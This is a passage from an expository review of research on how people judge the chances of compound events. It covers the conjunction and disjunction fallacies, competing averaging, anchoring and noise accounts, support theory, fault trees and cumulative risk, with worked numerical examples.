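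From the first round to the second, the correlation between estimated and true chances rose from 0.62 to 0.79 for single draws and from 0.41 to 0.62 for pairs, so people became better at telling likely pairs from unlikely ones. But they still overestimated the pairs by 0.17 on average, compared with 0.18 in the first round, and they committed the conjunction fallacy on about half of the pairs in both rounds. Their estimates for single draws were only 0.03 to 0.04 too high, so most of the error came from combining the two chances.

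The second experiment made that step easier. Forty-one students watched 100 draws from each of four boxes in each of three rounds, and estimated the chance of drawing a coloured marble from each box. About half of the students could then see their estimates on the screen next to the boxes while they judged the pairs. The others had to remember their estimates.

| Average over three rounds | Estimates from memory | Own estimates on screen |
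|---|---|---|
| Overestimate for pairs | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Correlation with true chances | 0.38 | 0.71 |
| Share of conjunction fallacies | 58% | 41% |

The difference in fallacies was not statistically significant, but the other two differences were. Seeing the numbers reduced the overestimate by more than half, although the numbers were the students' own and included any mistakes they had made.

Nilsson and colleagues also compared each student's answers with two formulas, the product and the weighted average with β fixed at 0.8, using the student's own component estimates. Averaging came closer for 18 of the 21 students who worked from memory, a result unlikely to be due to chance. Among the 20 who could see their estimates, averaging came closer for 10, and one student's answers fitted both formulas equally well. In the first experiment, averaging came closer for 14 of 19 students in one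 round, which was a significant difference, and for 13 of 21 in the other, which was not.

Of the 20 students who had their numbers on the screen, by the third round eight committed the fallacy on fewer than 10% of the pairs and six committed it on more than 90%. Fischhoff's subjects had split in much the same way when he gave them plain percentages. The displayed numbers helped the students who multiplied to do so more accurately, but they also helped those who averaged to do so more consistently, which raised their fallacy rate. Showing people their component estimates therefore seems to help mainly those who already know to multiply them.

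These experiments are good evidence that many people combine two chances by something like averaging, but their scope was narrow. The groups were small, the draws were independent, and every chain had two parts. The students' answers were also compared only with the average and the product, so a student whose answers were closer to the average may have used another method, such as lowering one component's chance slightly.

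### Correct reasoning with misread memories

Costello and Watts (2014) argue in *Surprisingly Rational* that the error comes from misreading memories, not from using the wrong rule. In their model, a person judges how likely rain is by counting the remembered days marked as rainy. The person has the same small chance, d, of misreading a mark whether the day was rainy or dry. Compound events such as "rain and wind" have their own marks, so the person never has to combine two chances.

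Suppose the event truly happened on a share P of the remembered days. The person correctly counts a share 1 − d of those, and wrongly counts a share d of the rest. The average estimate is therefore

P × (1 − d) + (1 − P) × d = (1 − 2d) × P + d

If d is 0.1, a true chance of 0.05 becomes 0.14 on average, 0.95 becomes 0.86, and 0.5 stays the same. Random misreading pulls estimates toward one half, even though it doesn't favour high or low answers.

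For the pair of events at 0.5 and 0.8, this gives the familiar errors, raising the estimated chance of both from 0.40 to 0.42 and lowering that of at least one from 0.90 to 0.82. In other cases the errors are reversed. Two stages at 0.9 have a joint chance of 0.81, and misreading lowers the estimate to 0.75. Seven parts with a 0.01 chance of failing each have a 0.068 chance of at least one failure, and misreading raises the estimate to 0.15. The account therefore predicts overestimates for chains only when the chain is less likely than not, and underestimates for many-route events only when the event is more likely than not. As a chain grows longer, the estimate falls toward d but not below it, however small the true chance becomes.

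Costello and Watts supported the model with a test that doesn't require knowing any true chances. In probability theory, P(A) + P(B) equals P(A and B) + P(A or B), and random misreading shifts both sides by the same amount on average. They calculated the difference between the two sides using 83 people's estimates for pairs of weather events in Ireland, such as cloud and frost. On a scale of 0 to 100 the difference averaged 0.66, although the same people committed the conjunction fallacy on 49% of the pairs and the disjunction fallacy on 51%. They argue that there is no reason to expect heuristics to make the two sides match so closely.

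Averaging predicts the same balance, however, as Costello and Watts (2016) acknowledge in *Explaining High Conjunction Fallacy Rates*. The weighted averages for chances of 0.5 and 0.8 are 0.56 for "and" and 0.74 for "or", which add up to 1.30, the sum of 0.5 and 0.8. The totals match whenever the lower chance gets the same weight in "and" as the higher chance gets in "or". Anchoring also predicts the balance if people start from the lower chance for "and" and the higher one for "or" and cover the same share of the distance to the correct answer. A difference near zero means that people overestimate "and" by about as much as they underestimate "or", which all three accounts allow.

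How often people commit the fallacy distinguishes the accounts better. If a person misreads all marks equally often, the average estimate for "A and B" cannot exceed the average estimate for A, so an individual estimate will be higher at most half of the time. If a person averages the two chances, with some random error, the fallacy should appear at least half of the time for every pair of unequal chances. Observed rates break both limits. In a 1996 experiment by John Fisk and Nick Pidgeon, which used Linda's story and nine others, the share of people who judged a pair more likely than one of its parts ranged from 7% to 84%.

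At first Costello and Watts attributed fallacy rates above 50% to flaws in the problems, since rates fall when experimenters use bets or ask for frequencies. In 2016 they changed the model, reasoning that people should misread compound events slightly more often than single ones because judging whether a remembered day was both rainy and windy takes two decisions. This can raise the average estimate for "A and B" above that for A when the two have similar, low probabilities. With d at 0.05 and an extra 0.015 for compound events, their simulation reproduced the fallacy rates from 1996 to within 4 percentage points on average. However, for each pair it could try any joint probability consistent with the components, which made a close fit easier to achieve.

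If noise causes the fallacy, the least consistent people should commit it most, but the evidence on this is contradictory. In Nilsson and colleagues' first experiment, the correlation between fallacies and inconsistency was close to zero. In their second, the students who committed the fallacy on more than 90% of pairs were the most consistent. Costello and Watts found a correlation of 0.57 between fallacies and noise among 66 people, but they measured each person's noise from sums such as P(A and not B) + P(A and B) − P(A). These sums come out high for anyone who overestimates conjunctions, for whatever reason, so the correlation may be weak evidence that noise causes the fallacy.

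Repeated judgments have led to a similar dispute. Averaging two answers from the same person should cancel some of the noise and so reduce fallacies, but the 2009 experiments found more fallacies in averaged answers than in single ones. Costello and Watts reply that participants answered in steps of 10%, so their estimates for a pair and for its less likely part often tied, and a tie is not a fallacy. Averaging breaks many of these ties, turning some into fallacies. Their simulation, which included this rounding, produced fallacies on 16% of pairs with single answers and 19% with averaged ones, so the pattern does not count against the noise explanation.

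### Random misreading and the marble bets

In Bar-Hillel's experiment, most people preferred a seven-draw bet with a 0.48 chance of winning to a simple bet at 0.50, and preferred the simple bet to a bet with many ways to win at 0.52. The calculation below applies Costello and Watts's formula to these bets to test whether misreading alone could produce these preferences. It does not come from their papers.

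If people misread two events with true chances P and Q at the same rate d, their average estimates differ by (1 − 2d) × (P − Q). Because d is below 0.5, misreading can shrink this gap, but the more likely event still gets the higher average estimate. With d at 0.1, the average estimates for the three bets are 0.483, 0.500 and 0.517, in the same order as the true chances.

Individual estimates scatter around these averages, so some people will rank the chain above the simple bet by chance. If the scatter is roughly symmetrical, fewer than half should do so, but a majority did. By the same reasoning, slightly more people should have chosen the many-route bet than the simple one, but they did not.

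The explanation still fails if estimates of compound events are noisier. The simple bet has a chance of exactly 0.50, and noise leaves the average estimate of it at 0.50. For the average estimate of the chain to exceed that, people would have to misread marks for compound events more than half of the time, and then they would be more accurate if they believed the opposite of what they read.

The noise account does even worse if people misjudge the components and then multiply correctly. With d at 0.1, a stage with probability 0.9 looks like 0.82, and seven of those multiply to 0.25, so the person would avoid the chain. Costello and Watts built their model for events that people remember, and it may not apply to a bag of marbles described by an experimenter. If it doesn't, something else must cause the error with marbles, and that cause may well operate elsewhere too.

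### A nearly random shift from one component

Fisk, Marshall and colleagues (2019), in *An account of subjective probability judgment for joint events*, suggest that most people pay attention to one component only. For "and" they take the less likely one, for "or" the more likely one, and they then shift it up or down by an almost random amount, within the limits of 0 and 1. The other component plays no obvious part. In the form of an equation,

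estimate for "A and B" = lower chance + random shift

estimate for "A or B" = higher chance + random shift

Fisk and colleagues think that people learn this from experience. For example, a boy who hosts football games might need two friends to come, one who comes 20% of the time and another who comes 85% of the time. He soon notices that whether there is a game depends mostly on the friend who seldom comes. Whether someone can get a lift to the game from either parent depends mostly on whether the parent who is usually at home is there. Focusing on that one chance gives a rough answer without calculation, and they argue that it is usually close enough when information is incomplete and circumstances change.

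Probability theory requires the gap between the less likely event and "A and B" to equal the gap between "A or B" and the more likely event. In the example with 0.5 and 0.8, both gaps are 0.10. But if people choose each shift more or less at random, as this account proposes, their two gaps should be unrelated. Fisk and colleagues report two studies, the first with 80 participants who judged people like Linda. The researchers found that the gaps were unrelated and that the components played the separate roles they had proposed.

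This finding is compatible with a balanced addition law, because two errors can be the same size on average across many people and pairs without rising and falling together. Under averaging, the two gaps (0.56 − 0.5 and 0.8 − 0.74 in the example) are always equal in size, so the finding is harder to explain unless a good deal of random error hides the link.

If shifts go up as often as down, the average estimate equals the chance of one component, so people would on average judge a chain of two equal events to be as likely as either event alone. They would commit the fallacy about half of the time, whenever the shift is upward. But the average answer for three equal spinners was well below the chance of one spinner. The account can explain this only if shifts are mostly downward, and it does not specify when they should be.

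### One set of pairs compared with three accounts

Costello and Watts list the average estimates from the 1996 experiment for 29 pairs of events, along with the values from their noise simulation. Sorting the pairs by type and applying the averaging rule with a weight of 0.8 puts three of the accounts side by side:

| Type of pair | Less likely event | More likely event | People's estimate for both | Noise simulation | Weighted average |
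|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both likely | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| One likely, one unlikely | 0.24 | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| Both unlikely | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.19 |

Averaging matches people's estimates almost exactly for the 20 pairs with at least one likely event. The noise simulation, which predicted the rate of fallacies well, gives estimates that are 0.09 too low for pairs of a likely and an unlikely event. Anchoring could produce the estimate of 0.34 for those pairs only if many people started from the likelier event, because anyone who started from the less likely event, at 0.24, and adjusted toward the pair's true probability would end up below 0.24.

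When both events were unlikely, people judged the pair less likely than either event alone. Multiplying the two probabilities gives this result, but averaging them cannot. People may find it easier to see that two unlikely events will hardly ever happen together. The comparison also counts against the explanation that people start from one event's probability and adjust it without considering the other event. Their estimates for the pair were 0.10 above the probability of the less likely event when the other event was likely, and 0.04 below it when the other event was unlikely.

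The events in each pair concerned the same story, so they may have been linked, and the true chance of each pair is unknown. In 2009, Jiaying Zhao and colleagues found a similar result in experiments where the true chances were known. They showed people sets of 20 coloured shapes and asked how likely a randomly chosen shape was to have, for example, a certain colour and form. When the true chance was 0.4, the average answers in two experiments were 0.50 and 0.51. Costello and Watts's best-fitting noise model predicts 0.42 for this case, and noise of this kind can't raise an average from 0.4 to above 0.5.

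### What longer chains would reveal

All four accounts give the same kind of answer for a pair of events that are individually plausible but unlikely to happen together, which is the case most experiments have used. They part company when the number of stages grows. Here is what each would lead one to expect for independent stages at 0.9, if people who anchor cover half of the distance and people who misread do so 10% of the time:

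| Stages at 0.9 | True chance | Anchoring | Averaging | Misreading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| 7 | 0.48 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.48 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.51 | 0.90 | 0.20 |

Shifting from one component gives the same estimates as averaging if upward and downward shifts cancel out. The two-stage and four-stage chains would test the noise account, because only that account predicts that people will underestimate a chain. The longest chains would separate anchoring from averaging, because adding stages keeps lowering the estimates of people who anchor but not of people who average.

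An experimenter could separate averaging from a shift by keeping the probability of the least likely event fixed and making the other events more likely. If one event has a chance of 0.5 and the other rises from 0.6 to 0.95, the weighted average rises from 0.52 to 0.59. People who attend only to the less likely event would give the same answer, apart from random variation.

The experimenter would have to look at individual answers as well as the mean. If some people multiply and others average, the answers for seven stages will cluster near 0.48 and 0.9, with few near 0.7. If everyone adjusts partway, most answers will be near 0.7. The mean could be the same in both cases. Nilsson and colleagues and Costello and Watts studied pairs of events, and Fischhoff studied sets of three, so their data can't show how people treat a chain of seven or twenty stages.

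## Judgments about real events whose chances are not given

No one can calculate the chance of a peace treaty or a bankruptcy by counting, as one can for drawing a marble from an urn. People judging whether two such events will both happen must estimate the chance of each and how one would affect the other. The experimenter can therefore test only whether their estimates are consistent with one another, and because real events often influence one another, the product of the separate chances may be the wrong standard.

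### Estimates for "both" and the judge's own components

In a 1976 study by Wyer, subjects judged how probable it was that a person had two attributes. Their answers rose and fell with the product of their estimates for each attribute, but were higher than that product. One of Wyer's formulas, which Khemlani, Lotstein and Johnson-Laird tested against their own data in *The Probabilities of Unique Events* (2012), combines the product with the mean of the two estimates and would produce the same pattern. Partial averaging would therefore explain Wyer's result, but so would a belief that the attributes tend to go together.

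Beyth-Marom (1981), in *The Subjective Probability of Conjunctions*, tested a wider range of situations. The events were repetitive or unique, and causally linked or not, and she asked for estimates as either percentages or chances. She concluded that people use different strategies in different situations and that all of these strategies lead to overestimation. If she is right, no single explanation of the error will cover every case. Someone who adjusts from a starting number when judging repeated draws may use another strategy when the events form a story.

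Khemlani and his co-authors asked 39 people online about sixteen pairs of real possibilities, such as Honda going bankrupt in 2012 and Ford going bankrupt before the end of 2013. Each person gave a percentage for event A, for event B, and for both. These three answers determine the chances of A alone, B alone, and neither, and they contradict one another if any of those chances is negative. The conjunction fallacy is one such contradiction. Another is giving 70% to A, 75% to B and only 40% to both, which leaves minus 5% for neither.

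The answers contradicted one another on 56% of the trials, and 27 of the 39 people contradicted themselves on at least half of their trials. Three numbers picked at random between 0 and 100 would contradict one another about 83% of the time, so people did better than guessing. They also agreed to some extent about which events were more likely. In a second experiment, with 18 people, the rate of contradiction was 68% for numbers and 34% when people chose among seven phrases from "impossible" to "certain", a scale with too few steps to show small contradictions.

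The researchers had chosen the pairs so that the events were not independent. In half of them A made B less likely, according to an earlier group of judges, and in the other half A made B more likely. Averaging their published means for each half gives the following percentages:

| Pairs of events | A | B | Both | Product of the means for A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A makes B less likely | 39 | 34 | 29 | 13 |
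| A makes B more likely | 41 | 41 | 37 | 17 |

When A makes B less likely, the chance of both must be lower than the product of their separate chances. For such pairs, people's estimates of the chance of both were more than twice the product of their mean estimates for the separate events, so they were much too high given those estimates. (The product of the means only approximates the products individuals would have got, since some people may have given high numbers throughout, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap.) The estimates were also about twice the product for the other pairs, so people seem to have hardly considered whether one event would help or hinder the other.

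One of the pairs was a terrorist attack with a nuclear weapon in the next decade and a substantial decrease in terrorism over the same period. The mean estimates were 39% for the attack, 27% for the decrease, and 26% for both. These figures obey the conjunction rule by one point. But they imply that if terrorism decreases substantially, there is about a 96% chance that terrorists will also carry out a nuclear attack, which hardly anybody can have believed.

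### When a high estimate is right

Another pair of events was the discovery of intelligent alien life in the next ten years and an increase in government spending on contacting extraterrestrials. People gave these events chances of 20% and 18%, and gave both together 17%. The three numbers are consistent, even though 17% is nearly five times the product of the first two, 3.6%. They imply an 85% chance that governments would spend more if alien life were discovered, which is quite reasonable, and a 1% chance that there is no discovery but governments spend more anyway. Someone could argue that 1% is too low, but replacing the 17% with 3.6% would make the forecast worse.

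When one event makes another much more likely, the chance of both can be far above the product of their separate chances, but never above the chance of the less likely event. People gave a 36% chance to a significant upturn in the economy, 55% to President Obama's re-election, and 38% to both. Even if an upturn had guaranteed his re-election, the chance of both could not have been more than 36%.

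On 28% of the trials, people gave an answer close to the product of their own estimates for A and B. Multiplying would have been right for marbles and spinners, but here it ignores the link between the events, so the answer is too low when A makes B more likely and too high when A makes B less likely.

Asking people for the missing conditional chance does not solve the problem either, because their answer can easily conflict with their other estimates. Suppose A has a chance of 0.8 and B has a chance of 0.4. Even if B happens only when A does, it happens in just half of the cases in which A happens, so the chance of B given A is at most 0.5. By a similar argument, it is at least 0.25. Khemlani, Lotstein and Johnson-Laird (2014), in *Naive probability*, asked thirty cognitive scientists who had published on probability what limits the chances of A and B place on the chance of B given A. Some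 answered that there were none, some did not know, and only a handful gave the correct answer.

The order of the questions made a modest difference. People contradicted themselves on 62% of trials when they judged "both" first, and on 51% when they judged A and B first. Having the component estimates at hand also helped in Nilsson's marble experiments, and it helped more there than here.

No such link can excuse Fischhoff's subjects, who overestimated the chance that three unrelated events of their own choosing would all happen.

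### Linda and the meaning of "and"

Most students thought Linda more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman attributed this to *representativeness*, the habit of judging how probable something is by how well it matches a mental picture. They had another 88 students rank statements about Linda by how much she resembled the typical member of each group, and 85% placed feminist bank tellers between active feminists and bank tellers. That order is sensible as a ranking of resemblance but wrong as a ranking of probability, because adding a detail can't make an event more likely, even if it improves the match.

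Critics have replied that the subjects may not have understood the words as the experimenters did. In ordinary English, "we invited friends and colleagues" refers to everyone in either group, not only colleagues who are also friends. Hertwig, Benz and Krauss (2008), in *The conjunction fallacy and the many meanings of and*, asked 59 people how many of 100 women like Linda are "bank tellers and active feminists". The subjects then shaded the group they had in mind on a drawing of two overlapping circles. Fourteen (24%) shaded both circles in full, and their average estimate was 59 women. The 45 who shaded only the overlap averaged 10, which was not reliably different from the average of 7 that a separate group gave for bank tellers. In a third group, which judged "feminist bank tellers", everyone shaded the overlap and the average was 8.

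So a quarter of the subjects produced nearly all of the apparent error in that experiment. But Hertwig and his co-authors grant that the ambiguity behind this objection does not arise in the original problem, which concerns one woman. A single person who is a bank teller "and" a feminist must belong to both groups.

A larger experiment gives less support to the ambiguity explanation, even when people estimate numbers of women. In 2001 Ralph Hertwig and Daniel Kahneman, who disagreed about the issue, ran a joint study with Barbara Mellers as arbitrator and got mixed results. Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, repeated that study with 1,032 people and a plan registered in advance. Separate groups estimated how many of 100 people like Linda were bank tellers (9.9 on average), "bank tellers and feminists"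 (18.8), and "bank tellers and are feminists" (19.6). The last wording should discourage people from counting everyone in either group, but it did not lower the estimate. The researchers did not test the phrase "feminist bank tellers", which had removed the effect in Berlin.

They also asked about James, a rebellious man from a bohemian family, but the effect did not appear. The average answer was 18.4 for Republicans and 15.2 for Republicans and artists. A weighted average that puts 0.8 on the less likely component gives 19.6 for Linda, almost exactly people's average answer, but 21.9 for James. Whether people judge a pair of traits too likely evidently depends on the traits, so we can't tell from one striking sketch how common the error is.

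### Why a story can seem likelier than its ending

In Tversky and Kahneman's use of the term, an outcome can seem representative either because it resembles the situation or because the situation tends to produce it. Adding a cause to a story therefore makes its ending seem more natural, even though each added event makes the whole story less likely.

Suppose a furniture factory may close next year. There is a 0.2 chance that a cheaper rival opens nearby, and if it does, the factory has a 0.7 chance of closing. Without the rival, the chance of closing is 0.1. The story "a rival opens and the factory closes" has a chance of 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14. The chance that the factory closes for any reason is 0.14 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.22. A person who hears the story may focus on how likely the factory is to close once the rival opens (0.7) and pay little attention to how likely the rival is to open (0.2). A person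 who hears only the question "will the factory close?" may picture next year going much like this year and answer 0.1. The story then gets the higher estimate, even though the factory closes in every future where the story comes true.

If this explanation is right, people should commit the fallacy more often when what they know supports the added detail. According to *The role of ANS acuity and numeracy*, Tentori and colleagues found that the rate of fallacies depends on how strongly the evidence confirms the conjunction. This may also be why the effect appeared for Linda but not for James, though the replication did not measure how well each added trait fitted the sketch.

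In the factory example, the person who heard only the general question gave a low answer because the question did not bring the rival to mind. Tversky and Kahneman found the same thing in a task with no story. They gave students a minute to list seven-letter words. Students asked for words ending in "ing" listed 6.4 on average, while students asked for words with "n" as the second-to-last letter listed only 2.9, even though every word ending in "ing" also fits the second description. Other students estimated how many such words four pages of a novel would contain, and the median answers were 13.4 for "ing" and 4.7 for the broader category. People can underestimate a broad category because its description does not help them think of examples.

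### Real events joined by "or"

An event that can happen in many ways is a broad category of this kind. Researchers have disagreed about how often people judge "A or B" less likely than one of its parts. Carlson and Yates report that Wyer in 1976 and another team in 1984 found a substantial number of such judgments, while three other studies found few.

Carlson and Yates had 174 students rank real possibilities by likelihood, such as Syria and Israel signing a peace treaty by the end of the year and *The Cosby Show* finishing the season among the ten most popular television programmes. Each list contained A, B, "A or B", and one other combination. The students ranked "A or B" below at least one of its parts more than 80% of the time. Of the 83 who thought one event in the treaty problem was likely and the other unlikely, 78% ranked "A or B" between the two, 11% ranked it below both, and 11%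 correctly ranked it highest.

The students had to rank the events without ties, which probably inflated these rates. Someone who thinks "A or B" is exactly as likely as A makes no error, but has to put one above the other in a strict ranking. If people broke such ties at random, however, they would be wrong about half the time, and the students were wrong far more often than that.

People who average the chances of A and B would put the chance of "A or B" between the two. Khemlani and his co-authors suggest why averaging might feel right here. A statement that one of two things will happen leaves open which one, so it conveys less about the future than a statement that names one event. People feel uncertain and mistake that uncertainty for a low probability.

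A much larger study suggests that these errors persist when people have a number in mind for each part. *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026) describes how Huang and colleagues had 1,451 Americans judge, shortly before the 2020 presidential election, how likely Joe Biden or Donald Trump was to win various states. Everyone first judged single results, such as Biden winning Ohio, and then combinations, such as Trump winning Nevada or Biden winning Georgia. Participants still violated the probability rules for "and" and for "or". Some judged "A or B" less likely than A and less likely than B. Averaging the two can't produce that error, so it would have to come from noise or some other process.

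### Naming the cases

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed a general account of such judgments in *Support Theory* (1994). Its main idea is that people attach a probability to the description of an event and not to the event itself, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description A has some amount of support, s(A), which stands for the strength of the evidence that the description brings to mind. The judged probability that A holds rather than its alternative B is

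P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Suppose that A is a general description that covers two separate cases, A₁ and A₂. The theory assumes that naming the cases never reduces the support and usually increases it:

s(A) ≤ s(A₁ or A₂) = s(A₁) + s(A₂)

*Unpacking* means replacing the general description with the named cases. An event's judged probability rises when the event itself is unpacked and falls when the alternative is.

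For example, suppose a traveller judging whether a flight will be late gives "late" a support of 2 and "on time" a support of 6. The judged chance of a delay is then 2/8, or 0.25. If a delay is instead described as one caused by bad weather, a technical fault, or anything else, and each has a support of 1, the total support for a delay rises to 3. The judged chance rises to 3/9, or 0.33, although only the wording has changed.

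If the traveller judges each cause in a separate question, the total goes up again. "Late mainly because of the weather" has a support of 1. Its alternative includes delays with other causes, but the traveller may think mostly of a flight that leaves on time. If the alternative's support therefore stays at 6, the traveller gives the weather a chance of 1/7, or 0.14. The other two causes get the same chance, so the three answers add up to 0.43. Only one cause can be the main one, so they should add up to the chance of a delay, which the traveller had put at 0.25. If the traveller remembered the other causes each time, the alternative would have a support of 8, and the three answers would add up to 0.33.

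Tversky and Koehler report experiments in which, as predicted, unpacking raised the judged probability and the parts added up to more than the whole. The excess was larger when people judged probabilities than when they judged frequencies, and larger when the evidence fit several of the cases at once. A cough, for instance, fits a cold, flu and bronchitis, so a doctor who considers the illnesses one at a time may judge each one quite likely.

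With only two possibilities, the formula makes the judged chances add up to 1, and Tversky and Koehler found that they do. In the election study, however, Huang and colleagues found that participants' figures for an event and its opposite often did not add up to 1, even though they judged both in the same block of questions. So the formula misses at least some of the noise or bias in people's answers.

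### The car that will not start

Engineers often study how a system can fail by drawing a *fault tree*, a diagram with the failure at the top and its possible causes on branches below. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, drew several trees for the event "a car fails to start", with branches for problems such as a weak battery or a faulty fuel system, and a final branch for all other problems. They varied which causes had their own branch and asked people to judge how important the branches were.

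Suppose, for illustration, that people who see the full tree attribute 20% of failures to the starting system, 15% to the ignition and 5% to all other problems. If the experimenter removes the branches for the starting system and the ignition, those failures belong under "all other problems", whose share should rise from 5% to 40%. The actual subjects adjusted far too little. *Fault Trees* reports that people were quite insensitive to what was missing from a tree. Since the shares must add up to 100%, the causes that remained on the tree must have taken up most of the difference.

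Showing one branch as two separate branches made the problem seem more important, as support theory would later predict. But adding detail to the whole tree, or to some of its branches, had only small effects. This suggests that a cause's perceived importance rises most when the cause has its own branch and the judge has to give it a separate number.

People might give "all other problems" too small a share because they don't think of the missing causes, because they are unsure which branch a cause belongs to and file, say, an ignition fault under the battery, or because they trust that the tree includes everything important. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested all three explanations by varying the credibility of the cover story, recording which causes people could think of, and seeing how people sorted them. They concluded that failing to think of causes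 is a broad threat to estimates of likelihood, and that unclear categories can worsen the problem.

That conclusion matters for people who draw up their own lists, because they have no expert to trust and can define the categories as they like. They still can't count causes that never occur to them, so they are likely to give "other" too small a share.

### Judging the whole and adding up the parts

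In experiments with marbles and spinners, people underestimated the chance of events that could happen in many ways, even when they could see the chance of every component. With real events, they also have to think of the components themselves. Someone who gives a single number for "the car won't start tomorrow" is likely to go too low, because some causes won't come to mind and the ones that do may not raise the estimate enough.

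Judging every cause separately and then combining the answers can err in the opposite direction. Suppose a machine can fail in ten independent ways, each with a true chance of 0.02 this year. The chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or 0.18. An engineer who thinks about each fault in turn, with a vivid picture of how it would happen, might give each one 0.05. Combining these correctly gives 1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40, more than twice the true chance. Adding the ten numbers instead gives 0.50. The same engineer, asked only for the chance that the machine will fail this year, might have answered 0.10.

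People are especially prone to this error when chances are small. Fischhoff's subjects judged a single spinner's chance of 0.002 to be four or five times as large. When a judge adds up the estimated chances of many unlikely routes, the total includes the excess from each, so dividing the routes more finely adds more of these excesses.

A judge who estimates both the whole and the parts may therefore find a gap between them, because the low estimate missed some routes to failure or the high one gave too much weight to each. Dividing 100% among all the main causes and "no failure" forces the estimates to add up. But the subjects who looked at the fault trees faced much the same constraint, and they still gave too little probability to causes that were not on the list.

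## Repeated risks and plans with many steps

Tversky and Kahneman argued in 1973 that errors about compound events matter especially in planning and also distort judgments of how likely a complex system is to fail. A new product succeeds only if each of a series of events happens, so they expected its developers to be too confident that it would succeed or arrive on time. A nuclear reactor or a human body breaks down if any essential part fails, so they expected people to underestimate the chance of a breakdown. They inferred both claims from the structure of the events and from their anchoring explanation, and gave no data on projects, reactors or bodies.

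The claim about reactors is the weaker of the two, because engineers build reactors with backups. Suppose a cooling pump has a 0.01 chance of failing this year and its backup has a 0.01 chance of failing when needed. Cooling stops only if both fail. The chance of that is 0.0001, which someone with the bias will overestimate. If the plant has 50 such pairs, the chance that at least one pair fails is about 0.005, and the same person will underestimate how much higher this is than the chance for one pair. The two errors may roughly cancel, as they did when Fischhoff's subjects judged twelve sets of three spinners.

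Public opinion about reactors did not obviously fit the claim either. In the late 1970s, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein wrote in *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage* that critics of nuclear power seemed to think a catastrophic accident quite likely. They suggested that people have no direct experience of reactors running safely and hear about them mostly when something goes wrong. The paper did not measure these beliefs, but if it is right, news coverage can outweigh any tendency to underestimate the chance of failure.

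### How a small yearly risk builds up

There is much more evidence on a simpler kind of disjunctive event, a small risk that people face repeatedly. Suppose a house has a 1% chance of flooding each year, independent of other years. The chance that it stays dry for 50 years is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%, so the chance of at least one flood is about 39%.

Two wrong answers come easily. One is to repeat the yearly figure, and the other is to multiply it by the number of years.

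| Years | Chance of at least one flood | Repeating the yearly figure | Multiplying by the years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 1% | 10% |
| 50 | 39% | 1% | 50% |
| 100 | 63% | 1% | 100% |
| 200 | 87% | 1% | 200% |

Multiplying the yearly risk by the number of years works well while the total is small but gives a figure that is far too high once the total is large. Using the yearly risk as the total is always too low, and it hides differences that matter. *Understanding cumulative risk* (McCloy, Byrne and Johnson-Laird, 2010) compares two drugs with a 1% and a 3% chance of a harmful side effect each year. The difference looks negligible, but over ten years the chances are about 10% and 26%.

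Some risks can strike only once. A person who dies in the fifth year runs no risk in the sixth. The chance that such an event happens at all is still one minus the chance of getting through every year without it. McCloy and colleagues get this chance wrong for three shots of Russian roulette with bullets in two of six chambers. They count 15 sequences, 7 of which end in death, and give the chance of death as 7/15, or 0.47. But the sequences are not equally likely, because the chance of dying on the first shot is already 1/3. If the player spins the cylinder before each shot, the chances of dying on the first, second and third shots are 1/3, 2/9 and 4/27, which add up to 19/27, or 0.70.

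A low answer can also be correct if the risk varies from person to person. Suppose that 1% is the average yearly chance of a flood in a town where a tenth of the houses have a 10% chance each year and the rest never flood. Over 50 years, nearly all the houses in the first group will flood, so someone who doesn't know which kind of house they own should put their chance of a flood at about 10%, not the 39% that the formula gives. Failure rates for contraceptives are similar averages if some couples use them more carefully than others. A researcher who marks people's answers against the formula is assuming that everyone runs the same risk every year, and should state that in the problem.

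### What people answer

Shaklee and Fischhoff asked people in 1990 about the chance of avoiding pregnancy over several years with different contraceptives. McCloy and colleagues report that only half realised that this chance keeps falling, and those who did often underestimated how fast it falls. The others thought that it stayed the same, rose, or went up and down. These errors are worse than insufficient adjustment, since many people did not adjust at all or adjusted the wrong way.

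James Doyle's four studies, published in 1997, gave a more complicated picture. In one kind of problem, a natural hazard had a 0.005 chance of hitting a home in a year, and people estimated the chance that the home would be hit at least once, or would escape, over periods from a month to 50 years. For 50 years the right answers are 0.22 and 0.78. In another kind, the subject was contraceptives and the longest period was 25 years. By McCloy and colleagues' account, these were the shares of people who did not see which way the chance moves as the years go by:

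| Problem | Escaping every year (falls) | At least one event (rises) |
|---|---|---|
| Natural hazards | 25% | 16% |
| Contraceptives | 50% | 28% |

Most of the other participants calculated an answer, but only two people used the right method for the chance of escaping, and nobody did for the chance of being hit. The most common method for the chance of being hit was to multiply the yearly risk by the number of years, which gives 0.25 for the hazard over 50 years. With larger risks, this gave some people probabilities above 1, and some of them then dropped the method. For the chance of escaping, many people subtracted a fixed amount for each year, which makes the answer fall too fast.

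People who multiply or subtract in this way make the opposite error to compound-event bias. They also do not fit the anchoring explanation, because they adjust too far. People who repeat the yearly figure fit that explanation only as an extreme case, in which they do not adjust at all.

As with the spinners, an average can hide this split. Suppose a third of people answer 1% for the house over 50 years, and two thirds answer 50%. The average is about 34%, below the true 39%, although most people overestimated. Something like this may explain the usual finding that people underestimate cumulative risk. According to *Narrative visualizations* (2025), a paper on how to show people small risks that accumulate, work on floods by De La Maza and colleagues suggests that the average combines one large group that severely underestimates the risk and another that slightly overestimates it. A correction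 that raised everyone's estimate would make the second group's estimates less accurate.

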